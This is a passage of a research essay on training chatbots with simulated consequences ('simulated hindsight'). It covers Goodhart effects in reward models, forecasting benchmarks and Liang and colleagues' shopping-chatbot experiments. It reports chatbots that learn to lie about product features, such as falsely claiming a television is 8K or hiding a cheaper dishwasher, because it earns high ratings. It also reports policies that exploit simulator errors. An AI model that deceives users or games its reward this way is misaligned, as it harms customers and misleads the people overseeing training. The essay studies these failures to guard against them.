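A simulator can have many reversed pairs and still be very useful. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest simulated utility. True utility has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across answers. The simulator adds independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so simulated utility has a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.118.

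The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The winner's simulated utility therefore averages 2.51 × 1.118 ≈ 2.80. Real differences make up 1/1.25 = 80% of the variance, so the winner's true utility averages 0.8 × 2.80 ≈ 2.24. The simulator promises too much, but the developer still gets 89% of what a perfect simulator would have delivered. Larger errors cost more:

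| Standard deviation of simulator error | Pairs of answers in the wrong order | Simulated utility of the winner | True utility of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 35% | 5.61 | 1.12 |

Even in the last row, choosing by simulated utility is much better than choosing at random, which would average 0. But a developer who used the simulator mainly to forecast performance would be badly misled. With an error of 0.5, the simulator is unbiased over all answers but overrates the answer it ranks highest by 0.56 on average.

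The 80% rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which calls the effect regressional Goodhart. (Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) In the paper's experiments, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for true reward, which rose at first and then fell as optimisation increased. Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, because if it were the only problem, more optimisation would always help. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the policy moving away from the answers the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps.

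More recent evidence is kinder to the simple picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that optimisation behaves much like choosing among independent Gaussian draws with noisy feedback. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most

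σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Picking the best of 100 answers uses a K of about 3.6, which caps the gain at 2.69, close to the 2.51 that a perfect simulator achieves. A formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

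This is only partly reassuring about simulated consequences, because the labels in these experiments came from the same gold model that defined success. The errors therefore came from limited data, noisy labels and small reward models. If a consequence simulator overrates Z, every comparison that relies on it repeats the error, and a larger M doesn't remove it.

### When the gain disappears

The best-of-100 result depends heavily on the error being Gaussian. Suppose that, in addition to that error, one answer in a hundred triggers a glitch that adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to its simulated utility, regardless of its true quality. When the developer's sample contains a glitch, the developer almost always picks the answer with the largest glitch, and the true utility of that answer averages about 0.

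| Answers searched | True utility of the winner, Gaussian error only | True utility of the winner, with rare glitches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | about 0 |

The glitches are a crude stand-in for a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the limit in which the developer accepts only answers with extremely high scores. Such a score is more likely to come from whichever has the heavier tail, the error or true utility. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of accepted answers falls back to its level before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and true utility has no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

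Penalising KL divergence does not reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any average reward while staying as close as one likes to the starting model. It does this by very rarely producing an enormously overrated answer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a worse case, in which further optimisation lowers true utility.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but the ones they found were too improbable to be worth exploiting. Both models were fairly small reward models rather than consequence simulators, so whether simulator errors are light-tailed remains an open question.

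For the television shop, the tail of the error distribution may not be the main concern. Utility there lies between −1 and 1, so a simulator that uses the same scale can't be wrong by more than 2. Bounded rewards rule out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, but the result can still be bad. In the three-product example, all the numbers were within that range, and training still ended with the harmful product.

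Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the more doubtful assumption. They give an example in which the simulator is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes unbiased Gaussian errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers within one standard deviation of average. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting true utility at 0, but the Gaussian tails appear to make it 1. Either way, the gain stops growing, even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed. A simulator of purchases could easily have this pattern of error, because it has to guess most when a listing omits details, and such listings are rarely the best buys.

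Other assumptions lead to more pessimistic conclusions. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, Marklund and colleagues (2026) studied a related selection model in which an agent that optimises over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. The formal results don't show which of these models describes a given simulator.

### Cheap words and costly searches

A policy must do different things to exploit the customer's error than to exploit the simulator's. A false claim that a set is 8K works on any television whose listing the customer can't see, and once the chatbot has learned the claim, it can reuse it in the next conversation.

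With a decoupled simulator, the chatbot can learn to favour products like Z only by recommending them during training and receiving the inflated reward. If it starts out recommending Z in one conversation in a thousand, 10,000 training conversations will include about ten examples. If it starts at one in a million, there is only about a 1% chance of even one example, so training will probably never reinforce the recommendation.

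This search can be much easier than those figures suggest, because simulator errors may follow patterns, as in the earlier case of sets whose listings give no resolution. The chatbot can learn such a pattern from one product and apply it to hundreds. Optimisation also tends to lead towards such errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes strong optimisation as pushing a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. The chatbot's words also still reach the user simulator, whose mistakes come up in the section on training experiments.

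*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy that trained inside a learned world model of a team battle game with ten heroes and then played the real game. While the policy's performance was collapsing, its simulated reward hardly tracked its real wins, with a correlation no stronger than 0.37. Real kills and deaths had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with wins. The remedy was to keep retraining the world model on the policy's newest real games, which corrected the model in the situations that the policy had started to steer towards. This is practical for a game, but for advice it requires real customers to live with the consequences, which simulated hindsight was supposed to avoid.

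The mistakes of a fixed, decoupled simulator don't change during training, so a developer can search for them before the policy learns to exploit them. The developer can rank possible recommendations by simulated utility and check the top few against real purchases. In the three-product shop, checking Z would be enough.

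## Measured accuracy: when a simulated outcome tells the rater something new

The formal results don't establish how often a simulator is right, but people can measure this. Even when a simulator scores high on accuracy, a simulated outcome can improve a rating only if it contains something the rater didn't already know or hadn't worked out herself.

### Three sources of new information

The simulator may have facts that the rater lacks. If the shop's records show that one buyer in five returned set A, a world model with access to those records can predict a return that the customer can't.

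The simulator may also have better general knowledge. Suppose the customer and the simulator both see only that B costs $1,010 and that its listing gives no resolution. A language model may have learned from its training text that 8K sets rarely sell so cheaply and that sellers rarely forget to mention 8K, so it would predict a 4K set. This knowledge is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody has to put it in the prompt.

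The last source of new information is the simulator's ability to work through steps that a rater would skip. Suppose the customer wants to pay for a television in 24 monthly instalments and knows that she has about a 2% chance of missing any given payment. She imagines only an ordinary month, in which she pays. A simulator that plays out all 24 months many times will show her missing at least one payment in about 38% of futures, a figure that follows from the 2% she already knew but that she hadn't worked out.

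A simulator with none of these advantages adds nothing. Write X for the rater's evidence and S for the simulator's output. If S depends only on X and on chance, and the rater has already drawn every conclusion that X supports, then

P(good outcome | X, S) = P(good outcome | X)

Such a simulator can even make the rater less accurate, because she may mistake a simulated delivery for new information. Suppose B really has a 30% chance of being 8K, and the rater and the simulator both use that figure. If she ignores the simulation and always predicts 4K, she will be right 70% of the time. If she believes a single simulated delivery, she will be right only when it happens to match the real one. Both are 8K in 9% of cases and both are 4K in 49%, so her accuracy falls to 58%.

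### A rater at 65% and a simulator at 80%

Suppose advice is equally likely to turn out well or badly. The rater alone predicts the result correctly 65% of the time and the simulator 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.35 × 0.20 = 7%. When they agree, they are therefore right in 52 of every 59 cases, or about 88% of the time.

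They disagree in the other 41% of cases, and the simulator is right in 28 of those 41, or about 68%. The rater does best by following the simulator every time, which makes her right in 52% + 28% = 80% of cases. Her judgement never changes the verdict, but whether she agrees with the simulator shows how far to trust it. If she could check some outcomes against reality, she should start with the disagreements.

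This depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the rater is wrong in every case where the simulator is wrong, and in some others as well. They then agree in 85 of every 100 cases and are right in 65 of those 85, or about 76%. Following the simulator still gives 80% accuracy overall, but the simulator is now slightly less likely to be right when the rater agrees with it. A developer who uses one language model as both rater and world model should expect results closer to this case.

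The 80% is also an average over the answers the policy gave when someone tested the simulator, and training can shift the policy towards answers the simulator overrates. The table shows what happens as more of the policy's answers fall where the simulator is wrong, if the rater's own accuracy stays at 65%.

| Answers on which the simulator is wrong | Accuracy when following the simulator | Accuracy when the two agree | Simulator's accuracy when they disagree |
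| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80% | 88% | 68% |
| 35% | 65% | 78% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 12% |

After the second row, the rater would do better without the simulator, and in the last row even a verdict that she and the simulator agree on is wrong about two times in three. The original test would not reveal this, because the simulator still scores 80% on those answers in every row.

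Averages from real tests can hide clusters of this kind. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of published field experiments with about 78% accuracy, but did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside the West. If a policy's answers shifted towards those topics, the simulator would be less accurate than that average.

### Forecasting against people

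The largest comparisons between models and people use questions about public events, such as elections and prices. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model in the sample scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The median forecast from members of the public had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

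The gap to the superforecasters then narrowed. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the superforecasters were no longer statistically significantly more accurate than the leading system, from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), or than entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions generated automatically from data series.

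The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected to this frozen baseline in *Not So Fast*. Its earlier piece, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, pointed to the questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where superforecasters scored 80.3 and the nearest AI entry 75.8 on a rescaled Brier score (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions too.

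A forecaster may score well on market questions while adding very little new information. Dominus (2026) noted in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them scored worse than that price. None beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A program that copied the price would score almost as well as the best forecasters, yet it would be useless to anyone who could already see the price. A developer testing a consequence simulator should therefore measure how much its output improves the rater's accuracy, as well as how accurate the simulator is alone.

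The forecasting platform Metaculus has made its own comparisons. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises four quarterly contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. A score below zero means the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025. Only the −8.9 had a 95% interval that included zero. Metaculus (2026) said in February that professionals were still ahead.

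Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won one of the platform's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best available, and the cup covers only four months, so the result is weak evidence of how well AIs predict consequences that take years.

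Models don't need to match superforecasters for simulated hindsight to be useful, because the rater is usually an ordinary user or a paid annotator. Models surpassed the median member of the public at forecasting some time ago.

But part of the leading systems' accuracy comes from search and repeated work, which a consequence simulator may not have. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search in one live test made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. In a survey of 39 bot makers, prize winners used about 28 model calls per question and the others about 7. The survey can't show that the extra calls caused the wins, since better developers may also spend more. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen also attributes the advantage more to patience and reach than to judgement. The firm's system read election results in Amharic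 for one question, and he estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

The top 15 bots in the survey cost about $1.40 per question, so simulating two outcomes for each of 100,000 comparisons would cost about $280,000. A large developer could afford that, but Liang and colleagues used a much simpler set-up. Search would also find nothing about an invented shop, so the designer has to supply any facts about its products.

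### Predictions from the same facts

To isolate what a model knows or can work out, a test has to hold the facts constant. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) did this in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, using 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In late 2025, while fundraising was still open, models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and judged which projects would raise more money.

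| Forecaster | Pairs of projects in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 79% |
| Best of three investors with MBA training | 67% |
| Combined judgements of 346 managers | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | about 52% |

The models had no extra facts about the projects, so their advantage must have come from knowledge in their weights, better reasoning or consistency, which the design can't fully separate. A model compared every pair of projects twice, while each investor ranked all 30 by hand and each manager judged only three pairs. The best model and the best investor were also chosen after the results were known, which inflates both scores. With only 30 projects, the evidence that the best model beat the best investor is suggestive (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001).

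The figures are close to the 80% and 65% in the example, and combining people with models did not beat the best model alone, as expected from the arithmetic. Not every model did well. Llama-3.1-70B, which Liang and colleagues used as a simulator, did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter version.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested knowledge in the weights more broadly. She gave models the published plans of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects without web access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. On the 862 questions from May onwards, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting no effect gave 0.040, and predicting the average effect found in the other papers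 gave 0.035.

The square roots of these give typical errors of about 0.15, 0.20 and 0.19 standard deviations. The model's typical error was therefore only about a quarter smaller than that of a forecaster who expects nothing to work. Some of the remaining error is unpredictable chance variation in the studies. The result shows that the model's weights contain useful knowledge, but not that a human rater lacks it, because Vivalt did not ask people the same questions.

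Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) did something closer to user simulation in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments, then compared its simulated responses across conditions to predict each experiment's effects. Over 469 effects, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended. It was lower for a second set of 606 effects from 15 very large experiments, but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

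However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A simulated customer with this fault would react in the right direction to a change in the sales talk, but too strongly, so the feedback would exaggerate how much the chatbot's wording matters.

User simulators are also less accurate at predicting effects that depend on the person. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a warning might put off a beginner but reassure an expert. Much of the value of personal advice depends on such differences.

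Longer simulations are harder still. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had groups of simulated people play games long used in experiments with real people. In a game where players choose how much to pay into a common pot, first-round contributions were close to human levels for eight of eleven models. Human contributions decline over later rounds, but the simulated ones did not. Letting players punish each other raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. This is a difficulty for simulated hindsight, because the formal argument favours a long horizon and these simulations departed from human behaviour after the first round.

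Developers can add some of the missing knowledge. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies not in the training data, the best model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the original model did.

### Outcomes that nobody in the test could influence

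In all of these comparisons, the forecasters had practically no influence over what they predicted. A bot's forecast of the oil price does not move the price, the managers who judged Kickstarter projects did not fund them, and Vivalt's models did not affect the studies. No one chose the questions to make a particular forecaster overoptimistic, either. By contrast, a policy in training influences the outcomes and can learn to favour those that the simulator overrates, so a tournament score corresponds only to the first row of the table above.

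In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found a related weakness in models that predict human behaviour from descriptions of experimental tasks. When conditions differed from those in the data, some predictions collapsed and some reversed the true relationship, and standard validation didn't catch the problem. They studied statistical models built on language-model representations of text, so language models that act out a customer may fail differently.

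A consequence simulator must also answer conditional questions, such as what will follow if the customer buys B, whereas most tournament questions are about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters.

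Even a correct conditional forecast may not be enough, because the rater needs to know what a purchase causes. Suppose people who buy an extended warranty report more breakdowns because those who expect trouble are more likely to buy one. The forecast "if she buys the warranty, the product is more likely to fail" is correct, but the warranty doesn't cause the failure. A simulator that mistook this correlation for causation would mark down a chatbot for recommending the warranty. In real life, researchers can rarely see what would have happened otherwise, so the institute is testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position and change one thing.

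Forecasts can also change what they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that in some such cases no forecast is correct. If a shop announces that a set will sell out by noon, customers may rush in and make the forecast true, or stay away and make it false. The world model's prediction about B's resolution can't affect the outcome, because the panel is 4K whatever anyone predicts. Predictions about the customer are more likely to affect what she does if the chatbot passes them on to her.

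### Reading a correct simulation

Information helps only if someone interprets it correctly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models the option of simulating an action before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes onto targets and controlling a robot arm. On these tasks the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate and any failure to benefit from them came from the agent.

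Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Llama-4-Maverick used it in over 99% of cases, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of cases, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%, with a larger gain on the frozen lake task, from 77% to 89%. Average performance fell on every task when agents had to simulate before acting.

The agents often got stuck in loops of replanning, and those that ran more simulations tended to succeed less often. This may be partly because agents have more reason to simulate when they are already struggling with a hard task. On a separate set of questions about images, a video model generated the simulated scenes, and agents often used it to try to confirm an initial guess. If the guess was wrong, the simulation could make it look right. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several alternatives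 and comparing them.

A rater has an easier job than these agents because she doesn't have to decide when to simulate or what to do next, and newer models may use simulators better. But most of the models in the experiment failed to benefit even with simulator error removed entirely. A developer who measures only the simulator's accuracy will miss this problem, which could easily arise when the rater is itself a language model.

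The rater also needs to know how certain a prediction is. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident. Suppose a simulator always assigns 99% probability to the outcome it predicts and is right 85% of the time. Its Brier score is about 0.147, much better than the 0.228 of a rater who is right 65% of the time and states 65% confidence. Suppose the simulator then predicts that some advice will work, and the user gains 1 if it does and loses 10 if it fails. At 99%, the advice has an expected gain of 0.89, but at the true 85% it has an expected loss of 0.65.

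A single simulated outcome doesn't show this uncertainty, although models may be able to report it. In Vivalt's test, the models' forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a simulator that reported a range with each outcome could give raters some indication of how reliable it is.

### What the user values

Suppose a simulator correctly predicts that if a woman leaves her job, her income will fall by 20% and she will have ten more free hours a week. One person would call this a good outcome and another a bad one. A more accurate prediction of her income or her hours would not show whether she would consider it good or bad.

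Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the customer's needs into the scoring rule. A real customer might care more about the weight of the set or how it looks on the wall. If she rates the simulated result herself, she can apply her own values, but a model rating for her can use only what she has said and what people like her usually want.

Information from the person herself can narrow that gap. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* cites work in which researchers built simulated versions of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced each person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person did when answering again two weeks later. The interviews provided information the model could not have had otherwise, but few users of a shopping chatbot will agree to a two-hour interview.

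Suppose the customer who asked for 8K receives a 4K TV, never notices, and says a year later that she is delighted. Even if a simulator predicted all of this correctly, the designer would still have to decide whether to count the sale as a success.

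## Training experiments: what happens to the policy when the simulator is wrong

Forecasting tests measure a simulator while no policy is training against it. Two experiments instead trained assistants with simulated people and then had real people judge the results. Liang and colleagues compared simulated hindsight with immediate ratings. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared several simulated users with one another.

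### Three kinds of advice

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. Every case offers three options, each with a price and eight features. A listing may confirm a feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. The chatbot sees all the listings, and the user has one firm requirement and has to ask the chatbot about it.

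Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation, and 1,200 separate cases for testing. Llama-3.1-70B acted as both customer and rater. It picked the better of two shops either right after the conversations (immediate feedback) or after receiving the outcomes of its purchases (hindsight).

They used two main training methods, DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, unlike in DPO, a reward model scores new answers that the chatbot generates during training, so the chatbot can find answers that no rater compared. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B as the shopping chatbot, with the simulated customer's five-point ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. The oracle figures come from the version Liang and colleagues released in January 2025.

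| Feedback used in training | Rating, PPO | True utility, PPO | Rating, DPO | True utility, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

An average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they required, because no other outcome scores below zero. Customers still gave the chatbot almost perfect ratings. Partial hindsight lowered the ratings and made the average utility positive.

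Under immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO (p = 0.0001). This may be because a policy that can search for new answers finds more persuasive falsehoods, though the two methods also differ in other ways. Under partial hindsight, both reached 0.18. If the simulator had errors that were easy to exploit, PPO should have done worse there too. The equal scores are mildly reassuring, but only about errors that a 7-billion-parameter chatbot could find in training runs of this length.

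A utility of 0.18 is still low, though even perfect advice would average less than 1, because in some cases no option meets the requirement and the right advice is to buy nothing. If the three kinds of listing were equally common, at least one option would qualify in about 70% of cases, and perfect advice would average about 0.70. Liang and colleagues don't report the actual proportion.

Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course chatbots, which were built on Llama-3-8B. These settings add less evidence than they seem to. Each restaurant or course is again one of three options that either meets a stated requirement or doesn't, so none of the settings has consequences that unfold over several steps. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer causal chains may need other forms of simulation.

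They also gave general tests of truthfulness to chatbots trained only on shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which asks a model to spot made-up answers, the starting model scored 0.57, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.50 and the one trained on hindsight 0.58. On TrustLLM's hallucination tests, the averages were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50, in the same order. No simulated customer takes part in these tests, so the hindsight-trained chatbot's scores can't come from exploiting one. On HaluEval, though, most of its lead over the chatbot trained on immediate feedback comes from that chatbot's drop below the starting model.

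### What the world model could see

These results are informative about imperfect simulators only if the simulator had to predict something it could get wrong, which depends on whether the world model was given the product listings. It had to guess about the television the customer had bought unless it had the listings, in which case it only had to look the television up.

The papers don't settle whether the outcome information was ground truth or simulated. In the January 2025 version, Liang and colleagues wrote that after a purchase "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome", but they also wrote that the method lacks privileged information on real outcomes, which suggests simulation. In the June 2025 version, they removed the first statement and described a world model that simulates the outcome. The utilities for immediate feedback and partial hindsight are identical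 in the two versions, so the new wording probably describes the same experiment.

The way the shop generates its products is stronger evidence. The software picks a price band and then a description for each feature, apparently without regard to the price. If the world model were given only the fact that the customer had paid $1,010 for set B, it couldn't predict whether B was 8K. Its simulated deliveries would disappoint customers who had received honest advice as often as customers who had been lied to. Training on them couldn't teach the chatbot to describe products accurately, yet the chatbot did learn to do so.

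Facts about the products must therefore have reached the rater, much more likely from the listings than from the conversation. The conversation also contains the chatbot's false claims, and a world model that relied on them would have simulated the delivery of an 8K television.

The main experiment appears to have tested a simulator that could look up most of the answers and had to guess only when a listing didn't specify the required feature. These gaps matter, since in three of the four published examples the chatbot trained on immediate feedback lied about an unspecified feature. But the simulator's main advantage was access to facts the rater lacked. The method remains untested on cases where the simulator has to predict something nobody has written down.

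Fact-checking alone could also explain the improvement. A rater who read the listings before rating would catch the lie about B without any simulated purchase. The hindsight raters learned a fact about the product that the immediate raters didn't, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of simulating a consequence from the benefit of checking a claim. A third group of raters, who saw the listings but no outcome, would separate the two. For televisions, I expect simulation to add little beyond fact-checking.

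### A smaller world model

When the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, served as the world model, PPO reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger world model. From a baseline of −0.71, that is about 93% of the improvement achieved with the larger model. The reported margins are ±0.041 and ±0.025, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.18 may be due to chance.

This counts against the idea that the error moved to the simulator without shrinking. A world model that erred as often as the customers should have left utility near −0.71. The chatbot trained with the smaller model did earn slightly higher ratings (0.49 against 0.41) for slightly worse service. A simulator whose errors favor the chatbot would have that effect, but the differences are too small to show that this happened.

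We can't tell from this result how much simulator error training can tolerate, because Liang and colleagues describe the smaller model as less accurate but don't report how often either model was wrong. Losing 7% of the improvement would suggest that training is quite sensitive to error if the smaller model misread 2% of the listings, but very robust if it was wrong about 30% of purchases.

### Two hundred shoppers

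Liang and colleagues tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online, giving each one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, and received replies the chatbot had generated in advance. They then bought something or left, and rated the service. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share of returns.

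| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Comparing people's ratings before and after they knew the outcome comes close to measuring evaluator error directly. People overrated the first chatbot's service by about 1.1 points on average, but their ratings of the second hardly changed. Their immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the second chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not detectably for the first (p = 0.47), so an immediate rating becomes informative again once a chatbot stops lying.

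Training had used only simulated people and outcomes, so this is good evidence that the benefit carries over to real ones. The main weakness is the small number of scenarios. Liang and colleagues report p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in true utility, and the paper's averages and spreads give that value if all 200 people are treated as independent observations. But people who used the same chatbot in the same scenario apparently read the same replies, so the result depends on only ten sets of replies from each chatbot.

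The difference in honesty is too large to dismiss on these grounds. The January 2025 version reports hallucination rates of 80% for the first chatbot and 0% for the second across the ten scenarios. If this means that the first chatbot made false claims in eight scenarios and the second in none, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The study has no group that used the chatbot without further training, so it shows that hindsight training is better than training on immediate feedback, but not that it is better for these shoppers than no further training. The participants spent no money of their own and wanted an 8K television only because the instructions told them to.

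### Ten out of ten

In a separate study, Liang and colleagues checked whether Llama-3.1-70B behaved like real customers. They had 30 people go through each of ten scenarios from the training data, visiting both shops and choosing the better one. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement. If the model matched the majority in 90% of all scenarios, it would agree with the majority in all ten about 35% of the time. At 80%, it would do so about 11% of the time.

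Majority voting also hides disagreement among participants. If 18 of the 30 prefer the first shop and 12 prefer the second, a model that picks the first counts as fully correct, although it disagrees with 40% of them. This matters little if a developer wants a chatbot that serves the typical customer, but the score doesn't measure whether the simulator can represent the other 12.

The scenarios came from the training data, which the chatbots produced before they were trained on the feedback. The check therefore can't show whether the simulated customer still resembled real ones when it faced the trained chatbot's sales talk. It also didn't test the world model, only the simulated customer and the rater.

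### A dishwasher that nobody mentioned

Liang and colleagues publish one conversation in which hindsight training went wrong. A customer needs adjustable racks and wants the cheapest dishwasher that has them. Dishwasher A costs $950 and B costs $770, and both have adjustable racks. C costs $584, but its listing has no information about its racks. The customer can't see the listings or the prices.

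The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claims C has adjustable racks, and the customer buys it. The one trained on partial hindsight says A is the only option that meets the requirement, so the customer pays $950. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the claim is also false, because B has adjustable racks too.

The customer's true utility is 770/950, or about 0.81, which is far better than the −1 for a dishwasher without the feature, but she paid $180 more than necessary. This outcome requires no error in the simulation. With partial hindsight the rater learns nothing about B, and so doesn't lower the chatbot's rating for the falsehood about it.

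Oracle hindsight raised average utility in the marketplace by only 0.05 or 0.06, so either such cases are uncommon or the extra information didn't eliminate them. Liang and colleagues don't count how often a chatbot concealed a cheaper option, though that count would distinguish between these explanations.

### A customer who takes every hint

The user simulator can also distort hindsight feedback, even when the world model is perfect. Suppose set B is 4K, and the chatbot can either mention in passing that B's listing gives no resolution or tell the customer plainly not to buy B if she needs 8K. A very attentive simulated customer buys C after either warning, so both warnings score 1.

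Real customers are less attentive. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% notice the passing mention and buy C while the rest buy B, and that 95% follow the plain warning. The passing mention is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the plain warning 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The simulator scores both the same, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for being clear.

Suh and colleagues tested what this kind of unrealistic user does to training. They trained copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the user simulator, which was always a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

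- The basic role-player is an ordinary language model with instructions to act as a user who has a given goal.
- The real-opening role-player starts each conversation with a message that a real person wrote, and makes up the rest.
- The persona role-player does the same and also gets a personality, such as being impatient.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations in WildChat, a collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models.

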